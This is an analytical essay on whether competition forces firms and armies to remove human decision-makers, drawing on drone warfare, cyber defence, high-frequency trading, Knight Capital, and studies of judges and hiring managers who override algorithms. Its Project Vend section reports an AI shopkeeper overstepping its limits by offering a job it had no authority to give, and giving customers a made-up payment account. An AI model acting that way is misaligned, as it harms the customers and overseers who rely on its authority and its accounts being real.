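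The deadline also depends partly on what a navy buys. If it puts the radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the same formula gives a range of about 235 km. If the radar can distinguish the missile from the waves, the warning time grows to about four and a half minutes for the fast missile and thirteen for the slow one. An enemy can respond by shooting down the aircraft or building a faster missile. Whether an attack is too fast for a person therefore depends on how one side's sensors compare with the other's weapons, and each side can spend money on either.

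The argument gets weaker quickly as decisions get larger. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. That is a very short time in which to decide about nuclear retaliation, and rushing the decision is dangerous, but people are fast enough to give an order. A warship at 30 knots needs about 32 minutes to cover the 30 km that the fast missile covers in 35 seconds, so a captain deciding where to send the ship has far more time than there is to fire the gun. A government that replaced its cabinet with software might save a few days on a decision to go to war, but no incoming weapon would force it to.

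Common Dreams (2020) reports that some American strategists think machines must replace people even in senior command, because information from sensors is growing so fast and battles that once took days or weeks could take hours or minutes. Others call this future "hyperwar". *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, a Marine Corps University publication, describes hyperwar as a conflict in which people may make almost none of the decisions. It also quotes the Marines' manual, *Warfighting*, which says a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" because a commander must first recognise what the problem is.

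The hyperwar argument depends on whole battles speeding up. Faster missiles aren't enough, because troops still have to move and ships still have to reload. The argument could hold for a battle fought almost entirely between drones already in place, though a commander would still have chosen where to place them. In the 1960s, analysts were predicting that human performance would matter much less in combat, and *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) concludes that such predictions were exaggerated. Machines have improved enormously since 2015, so the paper is better evidence of how past forecasts have fared than of what current systems can do.

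### More targets than operators

The argument from number can apply even when nothing is moving quickly. If a drone flight takes 20 minutes and a pilot steers throughout, one pilot can manage three flights an hour. If software flies the route and finishes the attack, and the pilot spends 2 minutes choosing the target, the same pilot can manage thirty. An army short of people would find this tenfold gain very attractive, and could get all of it with humans still choosing the targets.

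Removing the last 2 minutes would raise the limit again, so the argument for automation still applies. But each further step saves less labour per flight, and drones, explosives and launch crews may run out before the pilots' attention does. A country could also add pilots, though this is a poor remedy if it is already short of soldiers.

Ukraine is such a country. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, relays a Business Insider report that Ukraine sees autonomy as a way for its smaller army to stand up to Russia's, by reducing the number of decisions each operator has to make and potentially letting one person control many systems at once. The report describes such control as an aim. The autonomy Ukrainian forces have been shown to use so far addresses a different problem.

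### Jamming and the drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam satellite navigation and radio links. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* explains that the operator finds and marks a target on the video feed, and guidance software then tracks it. If the link fails during the last seconds, the drone carries on to the object the operator marked.

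Zhluktenko calls this quite useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. Jamming is one cause, but some drones also lose the signal through their own manoeuvres. The Hornet, an attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite. According to UNIAN, he also says that all the systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a large degree.

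His testimony is fairly good evidence that target lock is in regular use, because he works with the people who use it, but he gives no figure for how often a locked drone hits the right target. Claims from manufacturers and governments deserve more caution. The Fourth Law, a company, sells a module called the TFL-1 that it says lets a drone finish its attack without the operator. Ukraine's defence ministry, which is promoting the country's arms industry, makes a similar claim for the LITAVR drone. Ukraine also says that in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. If so, those drones did more than target lock does, but this is the attacker's own account of a famous success.

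An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, by the Ukrainian agency UNN, describes a middle case in which an operator can guide a drone to the target's area, and the drone then searches for the target and identifies it without contact with the operator. The operator chooses the place and the kind of target, but not the particular object. The same expert doubts that operators will disappear in the short or even the medium term. He warns that a drone sent 200 km alone might develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

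Russia has adapted too. In October 2026, Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned that Russia's Geran attack drones now navigate by comparing the ground with stored map images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). He has also said that jamming over Kyiv stops drones that depend on satellites or radio, while autonomous ones still strike the city (UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*). Jamming therefore creates real competitive pressure to automate. But image matching automates the drone's navigation, and people can still choose its target before launch.

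Competition has also produced a way to resist jamming that keeps the human operator. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Jamming therefore doesn't have to lead to autonomy on short flights, where soldiers under extreme pressure to win have chosen in large numbers to keep the operator connected. But a drone can go no farther than its cable, so long-range strikes still create pressure towards autonomy.

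### Cyber defence

Requiring a person to approve every action is hardest to justify in cyber defence, where attacks travel at network speed, software can carry out the whole defence, and mistakes are often easier to undo than a missile strike. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker cited in a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's makers project that it will fall to an hour later in 2026 and to a minute by 2028.

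Tools that find such flaws are also beginning to write the repairs, which a person then reviews. The author thinks that in some settings this review ensures defeat. A half-hour review takes about 2% of a day, so at present a single review is rarely the reason a defender repairs a flaw too late. If the projection for 2028 comes true, the same review will take thirty times as long as the attacker needs. That is only a projection, though, and a particular defender may be attacked later than the first target anywhere in the world.

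The number of decisions may be a more pressing problem than their speed. The article mentions a report from Anthropic, an AI company, that its model Claude had identified over 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. If each repair took half an hour to review, one reviewer would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to review 500 repairs, and attackers could exploit the remaining flaws in the meantime. Twenty reviewers could finish in under two working days, if the defender could find that many qualified people.

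The author argues that if reviewers lack competence or time, their approval still delays the defender but no longer catches mistakes. He concedes that reviewers catch real errors in some settings and should stay there, and that the evidence needed to trust most autonomous military systems doesn't yet exist. His claim that full human control against a machine-speed enemy "guarantees we lose" goes beyond his evidence, because the tracker measures attackers and doesn't compare defenders who keep their reviews with those who drop them.

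Still, his distinction between reversible and irreversible actions is a sensible way to decide when approval is worth the delay. If software wrongly repairs an isolated computer, an engineer can usually restore the old version. Requiring approval would prevent only a small loss, so dropping it makes sense even if that saves little time. If the software cuts a hospital off from its network, patients are harmed, and restoring the connection won't undo that harm. Work's 2016 exception for cyber warfare was therefore reasonable for many actions but too broad for the whole field.

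### The chocolate factory

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that people in machine-speed combat systems will either impair those systems or only appear to control them. They illustrate this with a scene from the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. When the women fall behind, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths, blouses and hats. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolate has got past them, concludes that all is well, and orders the belt to go faster.

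They argue that the complementary abilities of people and AI are not enough if conditions undermine them, contrary to the popular view that people with AI will beat either alone. They expect masses of sensors and drones to require decisions faster than people can make them. A backlog will form, and each delayed decision will rest on older information, which makes the next one worse. Officers will improvise, because giving up goes against military culture and everyone who might help will be just as busy.

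Hill and Gerras describe three kinds of improvisation. An officer may approve many small recommendations at once, which leaves the details to the machine. He may accept whatever the machine recommends. Or he may change the settings without permission, such as by giving himself longer deadlines, hiding detail from the screen, or letting the machine handle more cases alone. In each case an official could still report that a human was in the loop. Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal machines that decide without people are "probably inevitable", though they say they take no pleasure in it.

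The account of bundling is persuasive because it doesn't assume that anyone is lazy or acting in bad faith. Someone who approves a plan containing fifty strikes has made a real decision about the plan, but may not have made one about each strike. The Modern War Institute at West Point has published a related concern, that commanders will have less time to understand a machine's logic as the decision cycle shortens. But the article is mostly a prediction. Its main evidence from combat is the testimony of Israeli officers about target review in Gaza, one of whom spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. At that rate, sixty reviews take only 20 minutes, so the machine's speed alone can't explain why he rushed.

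The argument also assumes that nobody can slow the pace of decisions. That is true when the enemy sets the pace, as when missiles are approaching a ship. But when an army is drawing up its own list of targets, its commanders control much of the pace. They can have the software propose fewer targets or assign more people to examine them. They may lose some opportunities, since a target can move away during the review, and a rival may accept fewer delays. But a missed opportunity is usually a smaller loss than a sunk ship, and an army that can survive it is under pressure to automate but isn't forced to.

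The failure of an overloaded person also does not show that the machine would do better alone. Hill and Gerras are right that small errors spread quickly in a system whose parts depend closely on one another. But machines make errors too, and those would spread through the same system with nobody to notice them. The sitcom compares a slow belt with a fast one, so it does not show whether a machine alone would do better than one whose reviewer has a manageable workload.

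### Deciding in advance

People can also make decisions in advance. They can specify what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. A captain might allow a gun to fire only at objects that approach the ship above a certain speed, and only while the ship is in dangerous waters. The captain can take a week to set these limits, even if the gun has only 15 seconds to respond.

Limits of this kind can reduce errors even if the machine gets no more accurate. Suppose an armed drone mistakes one in a thousand civilian trucks for a missile launcher, and 50 civilian trucks pass beneath it each hour. If the drone can strike repeatedly, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.05 in one hour and 2.4 in two days. Over open sea, where there are no trucks, it would make no such attacks. A drone with a single warhead could make at most one. People who never see the truck can therefore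 control much of the risk by choosing the area, duration and payload.

It is harder to say whether they have *decided* to attack the truck. Quillette's writer would say yes. He argues that a machine following rules no more decides than a recorder does when it tapes a programme, and that the person who put in the rules at installation made the real decision. He also holds people who train machines on examples responsible for what the machines do, even if they can't explain it, and he thinks that ignorance would make them reckless.

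Treating the installation of a machine as the human decision is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't work as an account of control. By that standard, a fully automated army would remain under human decision for ever, even after everyone who had set it up was dead. The account also fits learned behaviour badly. A person who writes the rule "fire at anything approaching faster than 600 metres a second" knows what it covers, but someone who has trained a system on a million pictures of vehicles may be responsible for what it hits without clearly knowing what that will be.

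A better test is whether the person could have predicted, at the time, roughly what the machine would attack and why. The captain with the gun passes, and so does the drone pilot who marks a tank a few seconds before losing the link. An operator who sends a drone to search an area passes if the area is a few fields he has just watched, but probably fails if it is a whole district that the drone will reach in three hours. By this test, limits set in advance count as human decisions in many cases, including most of those in which a person really is too slow. They stop counting as the area, the period and the variety of possible targets grow, and a commander who wants more from his machines will be tempted to increase all three.

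The limits also have to stay in place during the battle. Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise, for example by letting the machine handle more cases alone when a backlog grows. That would loosen limits that somebody set when there was time to think. An armed force can prevent this by locking the settings so that only a senior commander can change them. Changing the rules would then take longer, but that delay does far less harm than a delay in every shot, because the gun can keep firing under the old rules while the commander decides.

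## Do firms and markets have to run without human decision-makers?

People have handed most individual decisions in share trading to machines. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still arranged the large majority of deals. Almost all trading in shares, currencies and futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today) is now electronic. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) explain in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* that this change has, on the whole, clearly made trading cheaper, which supports premise 1. But most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The fastest firms have kept competing since then, first over thousandths of a second, then over millionths and even billionths.

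### The race for speed

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames this competition on the way exchanges process orders. Some firms make money by offering to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Suppose such a firm offers to sell at £10.00, and then a jump in a related price in Chicago makes the share worth £10.05. Everybody with a data feed sees the jump at almost the same time. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while its rivals send messages to buy at the old price. The exchange's computer handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's message arrives first, that rival gains 5p a share from information that they all had.

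Only the first firm to arrive makes the profit, so firms pay for microwave links, transoceanic cables and premises next to the exchange to arrive a millionth of a second sooner. Their rivals do the same, so nobody stays ahead for long. Firms that post offers know they will sometimes be too late to cancel them, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices. As a result, ordinary investors pay more to trade, even though they take no part in the race.

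Economists had trouble measuring the cost because ordinary market data leave out failed orders, which are needed to identify races. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for Britain's 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The roughly 2.2 billion messages included the replies telling firms that they were too late. For the hundred largest companies, they found an average of 537 races per share per day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

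These races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors roughly 0.005% of what they trade, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase. That hardly matters to a household, but it adds up to about £60 million a year in Britain. Their worldwide estimate for shares, around $5 billion, is much less certain because they extrapolated it from one exchange.

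A person who needs a fifth of a second to press a key is at least 20,000 times too slow to win one of these races. Premise 3 is true here in its strongest form, since a firm that required human approval for every order would lose every race. However, most trading took place outside the races, which accounted for 44% of trading even on the broadest definition Aquilina and colleagues tried. A pension fund can still spend a week deciding whether to buy a company's shares and leave only the purchase to a program.

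### Auctions at fixed intervals

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold an auction every tenth of a second or so. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval and process them together at a single price. A firm 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news broke so near the end of an interval that its order made that auction and theirs had to wait for the next. This would happen about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, all the orders would enter the same auction, and the firms would have to bid against one another for the share on offer at £10.00. Their bids would push its price towards £10.05, so the firm that had posted the offer would lose little or nothing.

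In a 2013 draft, Budish and colleagues suggested intervals of one second, which is still too short for a person to think about a trade. Their proposal would leave individual orders to machines and remove only the reward for being slightly faster than another machine. Still, it shows that the race for speed depends on a rule as well as on technology. Exchanges adopted the practice of serving whoever comes first when humans did the trading and nobody could exploit a millionth of a second.

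Several exchanges have proposed a smaller change, a speed bump that briefly delays incoming orders. If cancellations are exempt from the delay, a firm has time to withdraw an outdated offer. The Investors' Exchange proposed one in 2015, the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016, and Cboe EDGA, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange in 2019. Regulators have ruled on some of these proposals individually, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus on what the rules should be. They also point out that the few firms that profit from the race have a strong incentive to keep it going.

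No trading firm can escape the race by slowing down on its own, but an exchange could end the race for everyone who trades there. This is some evidence against premise 4, because the competitors already share a rule-maker that can see every message they send. It is weak evidence about rivals with no such rule-maker, such as two armies.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The danger of machine-speed trading became obvious on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the findings of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures on the S&P 500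 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

This was a bad instruction for a panic, because the more everybody else traded, the faster the program sold. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. By 2:45:28, the contract had fallen 5.1%, and fewer than 1,050 offers to buy remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

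According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The same seller had handled an earlier sale of this size partly by hand and spread it over more than five hours. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade very fast) did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could.

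The pause applied only to the E-Mini, and many individual shares went on falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some were at a penny or less and others were as high as $100,000, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Later that month, the SEC's chair testified that the regulator was working with exchanges on automatic pauses for individual shares.

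A machine stopped the fall more precisely than any official could have, but people had chosen the trigger in advance, and it worked by making the other machines wait. The seller also had 13 minutes to notice what its own program was doing, which is plenty of time for a person. The crash therefore supports automatic brakes for events that are too fast for people, but it doesn't support removing people from designing the brakes or supervising the programs. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, each followed by an orderly auction. Budish and colleagues argued in a letter to the CFTC that regular auctions would also make small crashes less likely, because more offers would be available at any one time.

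### Knight Capital

A programming error cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, destroying much of its capital before its staff could find the cause. Knight handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

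In the days before, a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function once it had bought or sold enough, and had not retested the function. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., new orders triggered it. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares. The firm ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

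Knight had people supervising its automated trading. Between 8:01 and 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit and couldn't stop the orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that worked, which made those malfunction too.

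When a firm is losing about $10 million a minute, people can't usefully diagnose a fault while the machine keeps trading. This is the best argument for taking people out. But a person could have prevented the loss earlier, without time pressure. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation might have averted it, and Knight didn't require one. If a second technician's check cost $1,000, it would pay for itself even if it prevented such a loss only once in 460,000 installations. Premise 2 is plainly false for this human check, which costs the firm almost nothing and doesn't delay any trades.

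Knight also lacked an automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure. The rule it broke requires brokers to have such controls and their chief executives to certify them every year. The law therefore makes a named person responsible for the machine's limits without requiring anyone to approve its orders. Knight merged with another trading firm in July 2013, so in this case dropping checks did not help a firm outlast its competitors. We can't infer from one disaster how often such errors happen, but Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but didn't look for others like it.

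### A shop run by an AI

Even the fastest trading firm has people who decide which markets to enter and how much to risk. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, tried to automate more of a business than that. They put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder, and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

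The first phase lasted about a month, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius was easily talked into discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius then announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

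For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also kept a human check on spending, because Claudius could not pay for anything itself and had to ask a person to make each purchase.

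The second phase included a small test of automated supervision. Anthropic added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights, Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite its chief executive. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Automating supervision may therefore add little protection if the supervisor makes the same mistakes as the system it supervises.

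Staff also had to step in when a decision required knowledge of the law. Both AIs were ready to make a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

Much of this evidence concerns 2025 models facing customers who enjoyed tricking them, and current models would probably avoid some of the mistakes. Anthropic also reasonably argues that an AI manager doesn't need to be perfect, since firms will adopt one if it matches human performance at lower cost. But the trial did not compare Claudius with a human shopkeeper, so we don't know how close it came to matching one. Competition also did not require the shop to run without people, since an onion contract for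 January could wait an hour while someone looked up the law.

### What large firms report

Large firms are nevertheless adopting AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit remained at 37%.

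Firms could still lose by ignoring agents even if adopters' profits stay flat. If every firm cuts its costs and competition then forces prices down, customers get the whole benefit, but a firm that refused to adopt agents would still suffer. In the game between two rivals, too, both can feel compelled to automate without either gaining from it. To measure this pressure, researchers would have to compare firms that adopted agents with similar firms that held back. They would also need to know which adopters had removed human checks, since a firm can use thousands of agents and still have people approve what they do.

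### How one slow step limits a fast process

There is a simple argument that the pressure to remove human decision-makers will grow. Suppose a bank takes ten hours to process a loan application, including one hour for a person's approval. If machines do the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes 5.4 minutes, but the whole process still takes 65.4 minutes, only about 9 times faster than before. If a machine also does the approval 100 times faster, the whole process takes 6 minutes, which is 100 times faster than before.

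Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the machines are *n* times faster, the bank that keeps the human approval takes 0.9 + 0.1*n* times as long as a rival that automates everything:

| Speed-up of the machines | Overall speed-up with human approval | Overall speed-up without it | Time taken with approval, relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
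| 10 times | 5.3 times | 10 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 100 times | 10.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1,000 times | 100.9 times |

If human approval takes 10% of a process's time, automating the rest can make the process at most 10 times faster. As the machines speed up, approval's share of the total time can grow from 10% to over 90%, even though the reviewer works as fast as before. A bank that accepts the delay this year may therefore not accept it next year. This is a good reason not to assume that checks will survive just because firms keep them today.

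Software development seems to have a similar bottleneck. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If we treat these figures as speed-ups of 2.8 and 1.3 times, they imply that writing code originally took about 36% of the time, though this is a rough estimate because more activity isn't the same as faster work. The other 64% could include testing, meetings and deciding what to build as well as review, so a firm that abolished review might gain much less than it hoped.

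### When the arithmetic misleads

The table shows how long one application takes, but the bank may care more about how many it can process. Fifty reviewers can approve 50 applications an hour, though each applicant still waits about an hour. If a reviewer costs £40 an hour and the average loan earns the bank £2,000, review costs 2% of the earnings. Many banks could afford that, particularly if reviewers prevent some bad loans. For a decision worth £2, like the average trading race, an hour of review would cost 20 times what the decision is worth.

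The bank could also have a person review a sample of applications, such as one in 50. The average time spent on approval would then fall to 1.2 minutes, and the average application would take 6.6 minutes. That is about 91 times faster than the original ten hours, so the bank would get nearly all the gain. Sampling works well when errors are small and similar, because a reviewer who finds one can look for the cause and correct the others, but it works badly when errors do great damage before anyone can respond. Knight's system made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so it would have made about 89,000 more during a one-minute review of a single trade.

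In many businesses, the slowest step is physical. If a shop's supplier takes three days to deliver, waiting an hour for someone to approve the order adds only 1.4% to the total time. Faster decisions also help little if there are no extra customers. An AI can reorder office snacks more quickly, but the staff will still eat only so many. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that downloads didn't rise in line with the additional software.

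Comparing speeds can also understate the pressure to automate. In the London trading races, arriving 10 millionths of a second late could be as bad as arriving an hour late, because the first firm took the whole prize. A mortgage applicant who waits an extra hour, by contrast, will probably still take the loan. How much a delay hurts a firm therefore depends on whether customers or rivals punish it, which a table of speeds doesn't show.

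### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Automation can also be very profitable for a firm while making its customers worse off. German petrol stations began to use pricing software widely in about 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). They had no list of the stations that had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how quickly it responded to a rival.

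Adopting the software raised a station's profit margin by an estimated 9% on average, but only if the station had competitors nearby. In places with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. If the original margin was 8 cents a litre, the 28% increase would cost a driver about €1.10 more on a 50-litre tank.

Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software, so these figures are less certain than they would be with proper records. The software is more likely to have weakened competition than to have simply helped stations predict demand, because better predictions should have benefited stations without competitors as well. A station gains few customers by cutting its price if its rival's software matches the cut almost immediately, so neither station has much reason to cut.

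In the two-player game, rivals who both remove their checks can both end up worse off, which gives them a reason to want an agreement. The two petrol stations, by contrast, both make more money at the drivers' expense. A manager who looked only at a station's accounts would see the extra money as profit and the automation as a success.

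## Do people who check automated decisions make them better?

According to premise 2, having people check a machine's decisions loses some of what the machine gains in speed, cost or accuracy. The usual reply, that reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes, is sometimes clearly right. One simple double-check might have saved Knight Capital. But reviewers also overturn correct decisions, so they can catch most of a machine's errors and still do more harm than good.

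### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from each error that nobody catches. Let *f* be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, *M* the loss from each of those, and *t* the cost of review and delay per case. (These letters replace the earlier ones.) The check pays if

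*p* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* + *t*

The left side is the average loss per case that the check prevents, and the right side is the average loss that it causes.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and overturns 4% of the correct decisions, so she fixes 30 and spoils 38. There are now 58 wrong decisions instead of 50. If every mistake costs the same, the check does harm even if her time is free. But if an uncaught error costs £1,000 and a wrong overturn costs £100, she prevents ten times as much loss with each fix as she causes with each mistake, and the check is well worth having. Now suppose that a better machine makes only 10 errors and the reviewer stays the same:

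| | 50 errors in 1,000 | 10 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 30 | 6 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 38 | about 40 |
| Loss prevented | £30,000 | £6,000 |
| Loss caused | £3,800 | about £4,000 |
| Left per case to cover *t* | £26 | £2 |

At £40 an hour, £26 pays for about 39 minutes of review and £2 pays for three minutes. When the machine's errors fell by 80%, the value of checking its decisions fell by more than 90%. If the machine made six errors or fewer, checking would lose money even if the reviewer were unpaid.

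This is because she now has far more chances to spoil a correct decision than to fix a wrong one. Ignoring *t*, the check helps only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M* / *pL*. If *L* is ten times *M*, the reviewer must be about twice as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one when the machine errs 5% of the time, ten times as likely when it errs 1% of the time, and a hundred times as likely when it errs 0.1% of the time. The reviewer in the example is 15 times as likely, which is enough at the first two error rates but not at the third.

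A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so the employer pays *t* and gets no benefit. A reviewer who overturns decisions at random has a *c* equal to *f*, which fails the test for all three machines. Real reviewers fall somewhere between these cases and the ideal, and finding out where takes evidence.

### Hiring managers and judges who overrule an algorithm

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, which is useful to firms whose median worker leaves after 99 days and spends several weeks of that time in paid training.

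Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and passed over a higher-rated one. They calculated each manager's exception rate by dividing the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies. The average rate was 22%. Their data after the test's introduction cover 445 managers and 91,000 hires. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher, the workers hired stayed in the job for 6 to 7% less time.

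The researchers tested whether these managers had unusually weak green applicants that month by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, and that estimate is uncertain. The researchers also found no evidence that managers were giving up length of service for better work, since exceptions brought no improvement among the workers whose hourly output they could see.

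This is fairly strong evidence that the managers overrode the test too often. It does not show that they should never have overridden it, since a manager who makes few exceptions may choose them well. The data also leave out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down appears to have made an exception. These managers did not generally supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The study's final version came out in 2018, and the algorithm it examines scored a questionnaire.

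Bail judges make a similar choice with more at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses data from October 2016 to March 2020 from a large American city where judges receive a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, along with separate scores for the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

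Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, which makes the algorithm hard to grade. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's more or less random assignment of judges to cases, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Defendants released by lenient judges therefore helped to show how those who were detained would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who locked up more people would otherwise have looked more accurate.

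Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. These checks matter because the main figures count a missed court date the same as a violent crime, which could understate the performance of judges who prevent the worst outcomes.

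The good and bad judges had similar politics and experience, although the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to things the algorithm left out, such as mental health, drug use and money, while the bad judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The bad judges also overreacted to vivid cases, detaining more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases after hearing about one defendant's arrest for a serious violent offence while on release.

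The court gave all its judges the same power to override, but *c* and *f* evidently varied a great deal between them. Judging by the average, the court would probably do better to let no judge override than to let all of them. It could do better still by letting only the best tenth override. To find those judges, it would have to record how each judge's overrides turned out, because their CVs would not be a reliable guide.

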